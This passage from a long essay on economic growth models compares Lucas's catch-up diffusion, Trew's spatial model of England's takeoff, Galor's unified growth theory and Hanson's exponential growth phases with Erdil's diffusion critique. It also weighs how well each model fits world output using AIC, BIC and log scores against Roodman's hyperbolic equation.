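| 2050 | 2.22% | 0.11 |
| 2100 | 2.07% | 0.03 |

World growth rises above the frontier's rate of 2% because the late starters grow much faster and produce a substantial part of world output. It peaks around 1960, then falls back towards 2% as they catch up. Catch-up can keep world growth above the frontier's rate for a century or more, but not permanently.

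### Lucas's results and his projection

Lucas's simulation uses many countries instead of three and produces the same pattern. World growth rises to a peak in the later twentieth century. Inequality between countries increases as some pull ahead, then decreases as more of them start to grow. Lucas thinks both trends match the historical record well.

He projects that in the twenty-first century the remaining stagnant countries will start growing and income differences will keep shrinking. World growth should fall back towards 2% because fewer and fewer people will live in countries with a large income gap to close.

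These are growth rates of income per person, so Bolt and van Zanden's output-weighted figures are a better comparison than GWP. Those figures fit the model only roughly. Growth slowed sharply after the 1960s, as one might expect after a peak, but it had almost recovered by the 2000s. This may be partly because real countries differ greatly in size. Lucas's countries all have the same population and start growing at scattered dates, whereas China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, both sped up after 1980.

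The catch-up formula can also be checked against individual countries. In 1950, American income per person was five times Japan's. Starting from that gap, the formula puts Japan at 73% of the American level in 2016, and Bolt and van Zanden's figure is 71%. But it works badly for the other regions that passed the simple takeoff test around 1950:

| Region | Share of American income in 1950 | Formula's prediction for 2016 | Actual share in 2016 |
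|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20% | 73% | 71% |
| China | 5% | 57% | 24% |
| India | 6% | 59% | 12% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 9% | 63% | 7% |

The formula would still predict growth that is too fast if India's takeoff were dated to 1980 instead. Even the smaller gap that remained in 2016 would imply growth of 7.4% a year, about twice what India achieved between 1980 and 2010. The formula seems to describe how fast a country can catch up when things go well, and many countries that start growing don't catch up that fast.

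### Trade and farming

Lucas (2009), in *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, tried to account for these differences. He compared growth from 1960 to 2000 in countries that were open to trade and in those that were not. Among the open economies, poorer countries tended to grow faster, as catch-up would imply. The closed economies showed no such pattern.

His second model follows the knowledge that people in a country can put to use, h, instead of income. The leader's knowledge, H, grows at a constant rate μ of 2% a year, and a follower's grows at

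μ × (H/h)^θ

The exponent θ determines how much a country gains from being behind. If θ = 0, the country grows at the leader's rate. If θ is about 0.63, a country grows at 7% a year when the leader is 7.4 times ahead, the same as in the earlier formula. For larger gaps, the new formula gives faster growth than the earlier one. With the leader 20 times ahead, it gives 13% a year instead of 9.5%. Very poor countries rarely grow that fast, so something must hold them back.

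One candidate is farming. In 1980, the share of workers in agriculture ranged from under 10% in the richest countries to as much as 90% in the poorest. Lucas therefore divides each economy into a city sector and a farm sector, with equations that Stokey (2018) reproduces in *Technology Diffusion*, a lecture on how producers adopt new techniques:

city output = h × (1 − x)

farm output = A × h^ξ × x^α

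Here x is the share of labour on farms, and A reflects the amount of land per person. The exponent α is below 1, as in Kremer's production equation, and ξ measures how much farms benefit from knowledge. Lucas notes that the model can't match how employment changed as countries grew richer if ξ is zero.

If workers move until one more of them would add the same output in either sector, the farm share is proportional to

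h^(−(1−ξ)/(1−α))

The share of workers in farming falls as knowledge grows if ξ is below 1. With α = 0.6 and ξ = 0.75, for example, each doubling of knowledge reduces this share by about 35%, so a country that starts with 90% of its workers in farming would have 58% after one doubling and 16% after four.

Farming slows growth in two ways. New knowledge raises farm output by less than city output, and Lucas also assumes that knowledge from abroad arrives more slowly in a country where few people work in the city sector. If the inflow were proportional to the city share, a country with 90% of its workers on farms would absorb foreign knowledge at a tenth of the speed the gap alone would allow. Growth would begin slowly and speed up as people left farming. This pattern fits India and China after 1950 better than the first model does, in which growth is always fastest at the start.

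The improvement requires five calibrated parameters, including μ, θ, α and ξ. Perhaps more importantly, a country's starting date no longer determines its future. A country that closes itself to trade or keeps most of its people on farms can stay behind for a long time.

But openness does not always help a poor region. *Trade, Technology, and the Great Divergence* models an industrial revolution that begins in two regions with inventions that use unskilled labour. Trade then leads the poorer region to specialise in goods whose relative price falls. Families there have more children and educate them less, and living standards in the two regions eventually diverge. The spread of technology between the regions narrows this gap only later, and can even reverse it. Lucas's catch-up equation includes the spread of technology but not this effect of specialisation.

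In Stokey's model, firms in poor countries may reasonably wait to buy labour-saving equipment even when they have access to it, because it costs about the same everywhere but saves less money where wages are low.

### What geography adds

In Lucas's model, countries have no location, so a follower learns from the leader as easily from the other side of the world as from next door. In models with geography, distance matters, and one of these models deals with the first industrial revolution.

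Trew's *Spatial Takeoff in the First Industrial Revolution* (2014) models England from 1710 to 1860. It adapts a framework that Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg's *Spatial Development and Local Technology* (2014) applied to the American economy in the half-century before it was published. Trew represents England as a line from the Isles of Scilly in the south to Berwick-upon-Tweed in the north, divided into 500 places. Each place produces either farm goods or manufactures, whichever yields the higher land rent. Workers can move freely, but part of any shipment of goods is used up in transport.

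Every year, producers in each place can use the best technology available anywhere on the line, reduced by distance:

usable technology = largest value of e^(−15 × distance) × last year's technology at that distance

A technique loses 14% of its productivity when it comes from a place 1% of the line's length away, and 78% when it comes from 10% away. Passing it through the places in between doesn't reduce the total loss. A distant place can therefore stay behind forever unless its own firms innovate, whereas in Lucas's first model every gap eventually closes.

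Firms can pay for a chance to innovate. A successful innovation raises productivity by an average of 1.4% in manufacturing and 0.3% in farming. Part of the cost is fixed, so innovation is profitable only for firms that can spread this cost over a large output. Manufacturers must also pay for energy, since the important new machines of the period used a lot of it. Coal in London cost about seven times as much as in Newcastle.

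Farmers around London innovate first, because farming in the South is already productive and the city provides a large market. As incomes rise, people spend a larger share on manufactured goods. Manufacturing expands onto cheap land in the North, where productivity is low, so average manufacturing productivity falls for a while. After about 60 years, some firms in Lancashire are large enough for innovation to be profitable. From then on, their productivity grows and the economy takes off.

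Across thirty simulations, the first manufacturing innovation came after 57 years on average, or around 1767, with a standard deviation of 3.3 years. Trew set the fixed cost of manufacturing innovation to produce this date, so it is not evidence for the model. He also chose the rate at which technology fades with distance to match the speed of the takeoff. When he added foreign trade, the takeoff came about 25 years earlier, and he raised the fixed cost to bring it back towards the historical date.

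Location is a more meaningful test. The model correctly puts the centre of manufacturing in the North, and its distribution of manufacturing workers is close to the one in textile employment records for 1817 and 1861. London had higher manufacturing productivity at the outset, but Trew calculates that its energy price would have had to fall by 56% for the industrial revolution to begin there. The model does less well on the South. The South loses all its manufacturing in the model, but its industrial employment actually grew again in the nineteenth century.

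The most interesting results come from changing the map. Trew kept average manufacturing productivity the same and rearranged it in three ways:

| Initial manufacturing productivity | When manufacturing innovation begins |
|---|---|
| Historical pattern | After about 57 years |
| The same everywhere | Immediately, across much of the North |
| High in London, the same everywhere else | Not within 150 years |
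| Historical pattern with the peaks smoothed out | Not within 150 years |

So two countries with the same average level of technology could take off more than a century apart, or one might never take off. Concentration matters because a firm has to reach a certain size before it will innovate. But concentration isn't always necessary. When productivity is the same everywhere, innovation begins at once, because London no longer attracts most of the manufacturing workers and nearly all northern firms are large enough from the start.

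In this model, cutting the fixed cost of manufacturing innovation by 5% brings the takeoff forward by about 14 years. But a 1% subsidy on the rent that manufacturers pay delays it by about 32 years, because manufacturing spreads over more land and firms take longer to reach the necessary size. These exact numbers are unreliable because the model leaves out capital and population growth, and small changes in costs shift the date by decades.

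Desmet, Nagy and Rossi-Hansberg (2018), in *The Geography of Development*, extended this approach to the whole world, which they divided into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. In their model, restrictions on migration affect a cell's technology because they affect how many people live there, and therefore the size of the local market and the reward for innovation.

A later model by the same economists, *Human Capital Accumulation Across Space* (Desmet, Nagy and Rossi-Hansberg 2026), mostly predicts that rich places stay rich and poor places stay poor over two centuries, whereas Lucas expects convergence. In this model, the cost of education varies from place to place, and regions with more educated people invest more in technology that uses their skills. Places trade with one another and people can migrate between them, at a cost, so contact alone doesn't produce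 convergence. The long-run outcome depends heavily on whether poorer regions can easily copy frontier technology or must first build up their own skills.

### Why anybody took off first

The largest gap in Lucas's first model is that it doesn't explain why growth started in 1800 and not in 800, or why it started in Britain. Lucas assumes that the leader starts growing in 1800. The model also begins with equal incomes everywhere, although British income in 1820 was already more than four times subsistence.

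Trew's model goes further because innovation begins only when firms find it worthwhile. But it starts in 1710 with a map on which northern manufacturing is already fairly productive. By 1750, 65–70% of the men in Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire worked in manufacturing and similar trades. Trew acknowledges that a full explanation would have to account for how the 1710 map arose.

In *Unified Growth Theory*, Oded Galor (2025) criticizes growth theorists for studying societies "parachuted" into modern growth. He means standard models of growth in rich economies, but the criticism also applies to the leading country in Lucas's model. Galor wants a single model to cover the long stagnation, the escape from it and the modern era, without an outside shock to start the change.

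His theory begins with the feedback between population and technology that Kremer described. In Kremer's production equation, with α = 2/3,

growth of income per person = growth of technology − 1/3 × growth of population

If technology improves by 0.1% a year and population grows by 0.3%, income stands still, as it did for most of history.

Galor adds education. When techniques change slowly, children can learn what they need from their parents, so parents have little reason to pay for schooling. Once the pace of change passes a threshold, education helps people cope with new techniques, and parents begin to spend on it some of the income that would have supported more children. As a result, population growth no longer keeps up with technology.

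At first, rising incomes lead families to have more children and educate them better. As technology continues to speed up, the return on education increases until parents choose to have fewer children and spend more on each. If technology is now growing by 1% a year, population growth of 3% would cancel the entire gain in income per person. With population growth of 1.5%, income per person would rise by 0.5% a year, and with a constant population, by 1%.

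Kremer assumed that people have fewer children once their income is high enough. In Galor's theory, they have fewer because the demand for education makes each child more expensive to raise well, which eventually outweighs the effect of having more money. A slow build-up can therefore lead to a fairly sudden change. The Malthusian balance holds for thousands of years, then disappears once technological change becomes fast enough.

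Galor proposes a second feedback, in which the make-up of the population changes. Parents who were somewhat more inclined to invest in their children may have had more surviving descendants, which would have made this inclination more common and encouraged further innovation. His main evidence is a study of nearly half a million descendants of European settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. The founders with the most descendants after several generations had moderately large families, not the largest. Children from smaller families were more likely to survive, marry and learn to read.

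This evidence is suggestive, but Quebec's population was small, had plenty of land, and was observed for less than two centuries. Galor argues that conditions there resembled those of early humans spreading into empty territory. Inferring a change in human populations over many thousands of years from this is a large step, and the population feedback doesn't depend on such a change.

Galor argues that regions took off at different times because these feedbacks operated faster in some than in others. He attributes the differences to institutions, culture, geography and colonialism, and says the feedbacks were faster in societies that protected property, traded more and shared knowledge. Trade could also widen the gaps between countries. Industrial countries specialised in goods that required skills, which encouraged education and smaller families, while other countries specialised in goods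 that needed mostly unskilled labour, which delayed both.

This theory explains why a takeoff happened at all much better than it explains where and when. Population size alone would have favoured China over Britain. The other factors can account for Britain's lead, but there are so many of them that they could probably have accounted for a Chinese or Dutch lead as well. France also fits the theory poorly. Its birth rate began to fall in the mid-eighteenth century, nearly a century before the rest of Western Europe, and Galor attributes this early decline to culture, not to demand for education.

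An economist could combine the two approaches. Galor writes that the industrial revolution and the fall in birth rates began in Western Europe and gradually spread, and he counts technology diffusion among the forces that shaped later inequality. His theory could explain the first takeoff, and Lucas's equations could describe the later ones. It is hard to say how much the later takeoffs depended on the first. In Galor's account, a region cut off from Europe could in principle have crossed the threshold by itself, perhaps centuries later. But by the time Britain was growing fast, every large region was trading with Europe or under its rule, so economists cannot tell from any country's later history what it would have done alone.

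## Hanson's growth phases and Erdil's account of their spread

In Lucas's model, each country switches from stagnation to growth once, within the last two centuries. Farming had brought a similar change thousands of years earlier. Perhaps the world economy has gone through only a few *growth phases*, long periods with a roughly constant growth rate, each of which began in a few places and spread. The economist Robin Hanson modeled these phases but left out geography. Ege Erdil, a forecaster interested in how AI might speed up growth, later used the spread of industry between countries to explain the strangest result of Hanson's model.

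### Adding up exponentials

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted growth phases to two million years of world output. According to Roodman, this was the first study of so long a period to use output instead of population. Hanson revised the paper several times in 2000, and the estimates below come from the May version.

Hanson took most of his data from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived output from population estimates. For the time before 10,000 BCE, he substituted two newer population figures: about 10,000 people two million years ago, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. The whole series has 54 data points.

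De Long's preferred figures also add a fourfold increase in output per person since 1800, to allow for goods that didn't exist then. Partly for this reason, output in Hanson's series rises 37-fold over the twentieth century, about twice as much as in Roodman's.

Hanson's first model is a sum of terms that each grow exponentially:

Y(t) = a₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term has a starting level a and a doubling time T. The total's growth rate is the size-weighted average of the terms' growth rates, just as world growth is an average over regions. A fast-growing term therefore makes no visible difference while it is tiny but eventually overtakes the slower ones. Hanson chose the levels and doubling times to minimize the squared errors in the logarithm of output. The growth rates in this table follow from his doubling times.

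| Phase | Doubling time | Growth per year | Largest term from | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1.2% | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 1903 | more than 6.3 |

The table's estimate for the hunting phase is based on little more than dividing two million years by the number of times the population doubled. Population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million by 10,000 BCE, which is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years.

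The sum has an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve Hanson could fit, which becomes infinite in 2004. The significance of this comparison depends partly on how many adjustable parameters each model has. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online essay about hyperbolic growth, criticizes Hanson and nearly everyone else in this literature for not measuring quality of fit systematically.

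The unnamed phase, which has a 58-year doubling time, is hard to match to anything in history. Hanson thinks it is there only to slow the transition down. If a term that doubles every 15 years replaced the farming term directly, its share of world output would rise from a tenth to nine tenths in about 97 years. World growth took much longer to rise from its farming rate to its post-1950 rate. Without the unnamed phase, the fit is visibly much worse.

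As Roodman points out, a sum of exponentials taken literally also implies that every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, at levels too low to notice. But a term that doubles every 15 years halves about 440 times when traced back from 1903 to 4700 BCE. Its value then would be a fraction of one person's output, with more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point.

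Hanson suggests a more sensible reading, in which a new phase is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In another version, people discover new phases by chance, and are more likely to do so in a larger economy. This second version is close to Kremer's argument that more people have more ideas, except that only a handful of ideas matter.

### A transition of adjustable speed

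To do without the unnamed phase, Hanson replaced the plain sum with a CES formula. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution", and economists normally use the formula to describe how easily one input can replace another. For an old phase x and a new phase y,

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how abruptly the new phase takes over. With a = 1 the formula is the ordinary sum. With a very large a, output simply equals the larger of the two parts, so growth jumps at the moment when y overtakes x. With a small a, the changeover is slow. The reason is easiest to see in the growth rate, which is

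(1 − w) × growth rate of x + w × growth rate of y

where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a). Suppose the new part is ten times as large as the old. If a = 1, its weight w is 91%. If a = 2.4, its weight is 99.6%, and the old phase hardly matters any more. If a = 0.094, its weight is only 55%, so the economy's growth rate is still about midway between the old rate and the new one.

The powers 2.4 and 0.094 are Hanson's estimates for the two transitions. He needed only three phases this time:

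| Phase | Doubling time | Growth per year | Largest part from | Doublings of world output | Power a at its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson prefers this version, which has the same number of free parameters as the sum of four terms but a slightly smaller error. He interprets the high power at the start of farming as substitution, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming instead benefited each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and farmers could use much of the new industrial technology.

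He also noticed that the phases resemble one another. World output grew about 480-fold in the hunting phase and about 190-fold in the farming phase, and each new phase grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson repeats both patterns in the abstract of his December 2000 version and uses them to guess how fast a future phase might be.

Together, these two regularities describe hyperbolic growth that happens in steps. Between hunting and farming, the growth rate doubled 7.9 times after output had doubled 8.9 times, which corresponds to an average scale effect of about 0.9. The same calculation for farming and industry gives about 0.95. Both values are closer to Kremer's scale effect of 1 than to Roodman's 0.55. So a model in which each phase has a constant growth rate can describe an economy that accelerates as it gets larger. Roodman remarks that if such phases continued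 indefinitely, they would also lead to a singularity.

But there are only two transitions to compare. Hanson adds a third case, the growth of the largest animal brains before humans appeared, but admits that this is not obviously growth in output. It also took about 16 doublings, which doesn't fit the pattern of eight or nine per phase. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a blog post that treats growth phases as the main alternative to steady acceleration, concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the phases' timing or speed to follow any pattern.

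### An industrial phase that begins in 2020

The last row of the CES table looks like a mistake. It has the industrial phase taking over in 2020, about two centuries after fast growth began in Britain, and growing at almost 12% a year, a rate the world economy has never reached.

Neither number describes growth that anybody has observed. The date is when the two parts of the formula become equal, and the rate is what growth approaches long afterwards. Putting Hanson's estimates into the growth formula gives the following path:

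| Year | Weight of the industrial phase | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1700 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1800 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 1900 | 23% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 45% | 5.1% |
| 2020 | 50% | 5.7% |
| 2100 | 69% | 8.0% |

The weight takes more than four centuries to rise from 10% to 90%. The formula gives a 2020 growth rate halfway between the farming and industrial rates, so the 12% is roughly twice the 2020 rate.

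Hanson explains the difference between the 6.3-year doubling time and the actual one, about 15 years when he wrote, by saying that the world is in the middle of a long, slow transition. He accepts that this would put much of today's non-farming economy in the "old" phase. The two parts are also hard to identify with real sectors, because the output of real sectors adds up, whereas total output at the crossing date is 2^(1/0.094), or about 1,600, times either part alone.

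Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting the next century. The sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise in world output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The CES version predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it placed the crossing date around 2060, but its industrial doubling time hardly changed, from 6.3 years to 6.4. Hanson concludes that the model is more reliable about growth rates than about dates.

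That conclusion seems too generous. The two fits agree on a growth rate far above anything in either dataset, so their agreement may come from the shape of the formula. Growth since Hanson wrote is also evidence against the 12%. His estimates imply average growth of about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, but Roodman's series shows 3.7%. De Long's allowance for new goods, if continued at the same pace, would close less than half of this gap.

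### One world curve, many starting dates

Hanson came close to making the spread of knowledge part of his theory when he suggested that the industrial phase was perhaps a new way for knowledge to spread. In the farming phase, seeds and tools had passed between neighbours, whereas scientific knowledge passed between specialists in the same subject, wherever they lived. As evidence, he noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was taking around a century to double, and that the number of American engineers had doubled every 10 years. He called this evidence weak, and his equations do not divide the world into regions.

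In an online discussion in 2022, Erdil argued that Hanson's formula gives a date of 2020 because it uses a single date for the whole world, without distinguishing regions. The industrial phase began in Britain and the Netherlands, then reached the rest of Europe and the countries Europeans had settled, then Japan, and later other places. The best single date for all these changeovers is a compromise between them, and only a very gradual transition can cover the whole period.

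This could explain the low value of a as well as the late date. Suppose every region switched abruptly from farming growth to industrial growth, but the switches were spread over two centuries. World growth would rise slowly, and fitting one transition to the total would give a small a. That small a would reflect the time industry took to spread, rather than the complementarity between industry and farming that Hanson inferred from it.

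Catch-up growth can also make the estimated industrial growth rate too high. In the three-region example based on Lucas's catch-up formula, world growth rises past the leading region's 2% and keeps climbing until about 1960. Someone who saw only this rise would expect the faster growth to be permanent.

The two explanations imply different paths for future growth. In the CES formula, the weight of the faster phase can only increase, so growth must keep rising towards 12%. If the industrial phase spreads from region to region, world growth should eventually fall back, as Lucas projects. The slowdown since 1973 fits Erdil's account better, although shocks could also have held growth down for a few decades.

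Erdil based his confidence in distinct phases more on social changes than on the output series. Industrial societies also moved to cities, had fewer children and became less authoritarian, and he thought that so many changes happening together pointed to a real break. He found a similar set of changes at the start of farming.

### The objection from Britain's growth rate

A critic in the same discussion replied that if industry was a new exponential growth phase spreading out from Britain, Britain should have shown the new growth rate first. But the industrial phase in Hanson's model grows by about 12% a year, and Britain was growing by less than 1% a year when its industrial revolution began.

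Erdil answered that the true industrial growth rate is around 3% a year. Countries that grew much faster, such as Japan and China, had started late and were catching up. He didn't defend the 12% figure, and at first didn't recognise where it came from.

This answer removes most of the contradiction, but it means giving up Hanson's estimate. Catch-up can't make 12% a realistic rate for the world, because world output could grow that fast only if the regions producing most of it grew that fast at the same time. Lucas's catch-up formula gives 12% only for a country that starts two centuries late, and only at the very beginning of its growth.

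A rate of 3% also conflicts with Hanson's claim that each phase is over a hundred times as fast as the last. Output that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, which would make industry only about 40 times as fast as farming, while farming was about 250 times as fast as hunting. The transition from farming to industry is the only one with good data, so if Erdil's correction is right, Hanson's ratio is a less reliable basis for predicting the speed of a further phase.

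The critic had a second point, which Erdil found harder to answer. Even if the rate is 3%, Britain doesn't seem to have reached it until the twentieth century. A British phase change would presumably have started closer to 1700, and an economy that grew by 3% a year from 1700 would have been nineteen times as large by 1800, which is far more than Britain's actual growth. The changeover was slow even within the country where industry began, so the spread of industry to other countries can't be the reason.

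Erdil conceded that the industrial transition was gradual even apart from different starting dates, though he still thought those dates played a large part in the shape of the world curve. He dated Britain's own transition from the first half of the seventeenth century to about the end of the Napoleonic Wars. After seeing estimates of British output, he said the whole picture was less clear than he had believed.

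This concession weakens his account but doesn't refute it, because a model can have regions that start at different dates and also speed up gradually once they have started. However, if each region starts gradually, the different starting dates explain less. If Britain needed nearly two centuries to change over, a small a in Hanson's formula may partly reflect a real feature of industry, and it is no longer clear how much of the 2020 date comes from geography.

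### What a formal version would contain

During the discussion, Erdil sketched a statistical model of growth phases that could compete with Roodman's equation. It has five free parameters, one more than Roodman's:

| What the model draws or sets | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Number of doublings in a phase, from an exponential distribution | 1 (the mean) |
| How many times faster the next phase grows, from a lognormal distribution | 2 (centre and spread) |
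| Growth in each year, which varies randomly around the phase's average | 1 (size of the variation relative to the average) |
| How smoothly one phase turns into the next | 1 |

The logarithm of a lognormally distributed number follows a bell curve, so the number drawn is always positive and occasionally very large. If the farming phase grows by 0.076% a year and the model draws a factor of 40, the next phase grows by about 3% a year. A simulation would grow the economy at one rate for the drawn number of doublings, then draw a new rate and continue.

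Unlike Hanson's fit, this sketch would not need a separate doubling time and date for every phase, because it would draw each phase at random from the same distributions. It would also give probabilities for output at later dates, which Hanson's curve does not. But it still treats the world as one economy. The last parameter would have to cover both the slow start within Britain and the delay before industry reached China, so the sketch leaves out the mechanism Erdil proposed.

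He said he would return to the question when he had a good enough model. No such model has turned up, from him or anyone else. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay about how fast economies might grow after advanced AI arrives, instead uses a hyperbolic equation for a single economy, with a scale effect of about 0.5 based on Roodman's estimate.

Lucas's model is the closest to a formal version of Erdil's account, but it covers only one transition and includes no shocks after a country has started. Adding the farming phase would be fairly easy. Each region would grow at the farming rate before its starting date and follow Lucas's catch-up formula after it, and world output would be the sum over regions. With shocks and a rule for when regions start, the model would need at least six parameters: the farming rate, the industrial rate at the frontier, the speed of catch-up, the size of the shocks and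 probably two for the starting dates. A gradual start within each region would require one more.

If the model took each country's starting date from the historical record, the total would match the world's acceleration partly by construction. Roodman's equation doesn't use those dates, so for a fair comparison the model would have to generate them itself, from each region's size or its distance from and trade links with places that had already started.

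## Which model fits the world data better, and with how many parameters

Hanson's CES formula fits the world data closely, but it has eight free parameters, while Roodman's equation has four. A curve with enough parameters can pass through every data point and still predict badly. Statisticians deal with this by adding a penalty for each parameter or by testing the model on data not used to fit it.

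### Likelihood, penalties and log scores

Both methods use the likelihood of the recorded data, the quantity Roodman maximized to fit his equation. Any exact history is extremely improbable under any model, so a likelihood is useful only when compared with another model's likelihood for the same data. Logarithms make the comparison easier because the contributions of successive observations then add up. If one model makes the record 55 times as probable as another does, its log likelihood is 4 units higher.

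The two most common penalties are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). *On the parametric description of log-growth rates of cities' sizes* (2023), which uses both to choose between statistical models of city growth, gives the formulas:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the highest likelihood the model can reach. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. An extra parameter improves the AIC if it raises the log likelihood by more than 1, and improves the BIC if it raises it by more than half of ln(n), which is about 2 for 50 observations. Going from four parameters to eight therefore improves the AIC if it makes the data more than about 55 times as probable, while improving the BIC with 50 observations requires a factor of more than 2,500.

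The BIC is more useful for finding a correct model, and the AIC for finding the model that best predicts new observations, according to *The exponential distribution of the order of demonstrative, numeral, adjective and noun* (2025), a linguistics paper that uses both. The choice between them often makes little difference. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) compared straight-line and exponential growth of income per person in 18 countries, and the two criteria gave different results only for Italy.

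The *log score* needs no separate penalty for extra parameters. To compute it, one fits each model to the data up to 1500, say, and records the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to what happened by 1600, then adds the 1600 figure to the data, refits and forecasts again. A parameter that merely fits accidents in the old data tends to make the next forecast worse, which lowers the score. A model that gives 20% to what happened scores 0.7 units more than one that gives 10%. Overconfidence can lower the score much more, since a model that gave the outcome one chance in a million loses nearly 14 units on that forecast.

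Some studies of world growth instead report R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to world GDP from the year 1 to 1973, with an R² of 0.9956. Yet this curve puts output at $468 billion in 1500 and $1,365 billion in 1820, compared with $274 billion and $741 billion in Roodman's series. R² can be nearly perfect despite errors of 70–85% that last for centuries, because output in 1973 was so large that the last few observations account for almost all the variation.

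The paper's preferred curve for GDP is a constant divided by the square of the years remaining until the curve reaches infinity. This corresponds to a scale effect of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55, but the data end in 1973, just as world growth began to slow.

### What the parameter counts leave out

The table lists each model's free parameters and the source of its numbers. The count of eight for the CES formula comes from the online discussion between Erdil and his critic.

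| Model | Free parameters | Data used to set them | Gives probabilities for GWP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's equation | 4: growth from reinvestment, scale effect, constant gain or loss, size of shocks | 36 GWP figures, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Yes |
| Hanson's CES formula | 8: three levels, three doubling times, two powers | 54 figures for world output, from two million BCE | No |
| Erdil's sketch | 5: one for the length of phases, two for their speed, one for yearly variation, one for smoothness | None | Yes, once somebody fits it |
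| Lucas's 2009 model | 5, including frontier growth and the advantage of being behind | Country incomes and farm employment | No |

The two parameter counts are not comparable, because Roodman's four include the size of the shocks, whereas Hanson's eight describe only a curve. Hanson's formula would need at least one more parameter, for the size of its errors, to give probabilities.

A starting date chosen by hand is also a parameter. If a diffusion model took a separate takeoff date from the historical record for each of seven regions, the dates alone would add about 14 units to the BIC penalty. A rule that generated the dates from each region's size and distance from the frontier might need only two parameters, which would add about 4 units.

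Lucas chose his model's five parameters to match facts about countries. If they stayed fixed while the model predicted gross world product (GWP), they would not count as parameters fitted to GWP, so a good score would be more impressive than the same score from an equation that was fitted to it. But Lucas did not calculate a likelihood for GWP, and matching the model to country incomes does not produce one.

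The parameter counts also leave out choices that researchers made after seeing the data. Roodman chose among four versions of his series, tried two ways of handling the boundary where output becomes infinite, and reported the one that fitted better. Hanson chose the CES formula after fitting a plain sum to the same data.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a more basic argument against extra parameters. Even someone who considers growth phases as plausible as steady acceleration has to divide that belief among all the possible dates and speeds of the phases. Suppose a phase could have begun at any time in 10,000 years, but the data fit only if it began within a particular 200. Only a fiftieth of the possible dates then fit, which lowers the model's log likelihood by 3.9, about twice the BIC's penalty. Another participant in the discussion found this only mildly compelling, because many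 industries seem to grow in bursts that level off. Christiano replied that productivity in semiconductors, batteries and farming has improved fairly continuously for decades.

Taken at face value, the fit of Hanson's sum of four exponentials could easily justify its extra parameters. Its average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for his best hyperbola. If the errors at his 54 dates were independent and followed a bell curve with those typical sizes, the sum's log likelihood would be about 93 units higher than the hyperbola's. The BIC penalty for its five extra parameters would be only about 10 units.

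But the errors aren't independent, because a plague that pushes output below the curve at one date usually leaves it below at the next. A flexible curve can bend to follow a run of such errors, and the calculation then counts each date in the run as separate evidence for that curve. According to Roodman, De Long's series also contains filled-in values for years such as 1850 and 1875, which raise n without adding information.

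*Growth rates of modern science* (2020) probably illustrates the same problem. It fits British GDP with a series of exponential segments. The BIC falls from 28 with one segment to −882 with two, which is overwhelming evidence against a single exponential. But the best fit has seven segments, and few historians would recognise seven growth phases in Britain.

Roodman has remarked that a curve plus an unspecified error term can fit anything. His own equation specifies how the shocks arise, which avoids this problem and makes it easier to see where the equation fails.

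### Checks on Roodman's equation

Roodman tests against exponential growth by removing the part of the equation that depends on size, which leaves a constant growth rate with random shocks. For the series that begins in one million BCE, the p value is below 0.0005. This means that the single extra parameter raises the log likelihood by at least 6 units, well above either penalty for adding it.

However, the test only rules out a single growth rate from the Stone Age to the present, which Hanson, Lucas and Erdil also reject. A world that switched once from almost no growth to 3% a year could fail the test too, so the result is no reason to prefer a hyperbola to growth phases.

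Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. This is also weak evidence that Roodman's model fits well, because he estimated its parameters from the same GWP data, and observations along a single path are far from independent.

In a stricter check, Roodman used the equation to calculate a distribution for GWP at each date from the previous recorded value, then found the percentile at which the actual figure fell. If the equation is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern over time. He checked the spread with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from an expected distribution, and looked for patterns by measuring the correlation between successive percentiles.

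The two versions with yearly data after 1950 fail on both counts. The versions with one observation per decade pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but Roodman warns that this may only be because a smaller sample makes the test less sensitive.

Even in his preferred version, the errors come in runs. The percentiles rise from 1820 to 1870 to 1913, and from 1960 onwards they fall at every observation. Seven independent percentiles would be in falling order only once in 5,040 tries. A run of seven in either direction would appear somewhere among the 35 steps about 1% of the time. The slowdown since 1960 is therefore hard to dismiss as a series of unrelated shocks.

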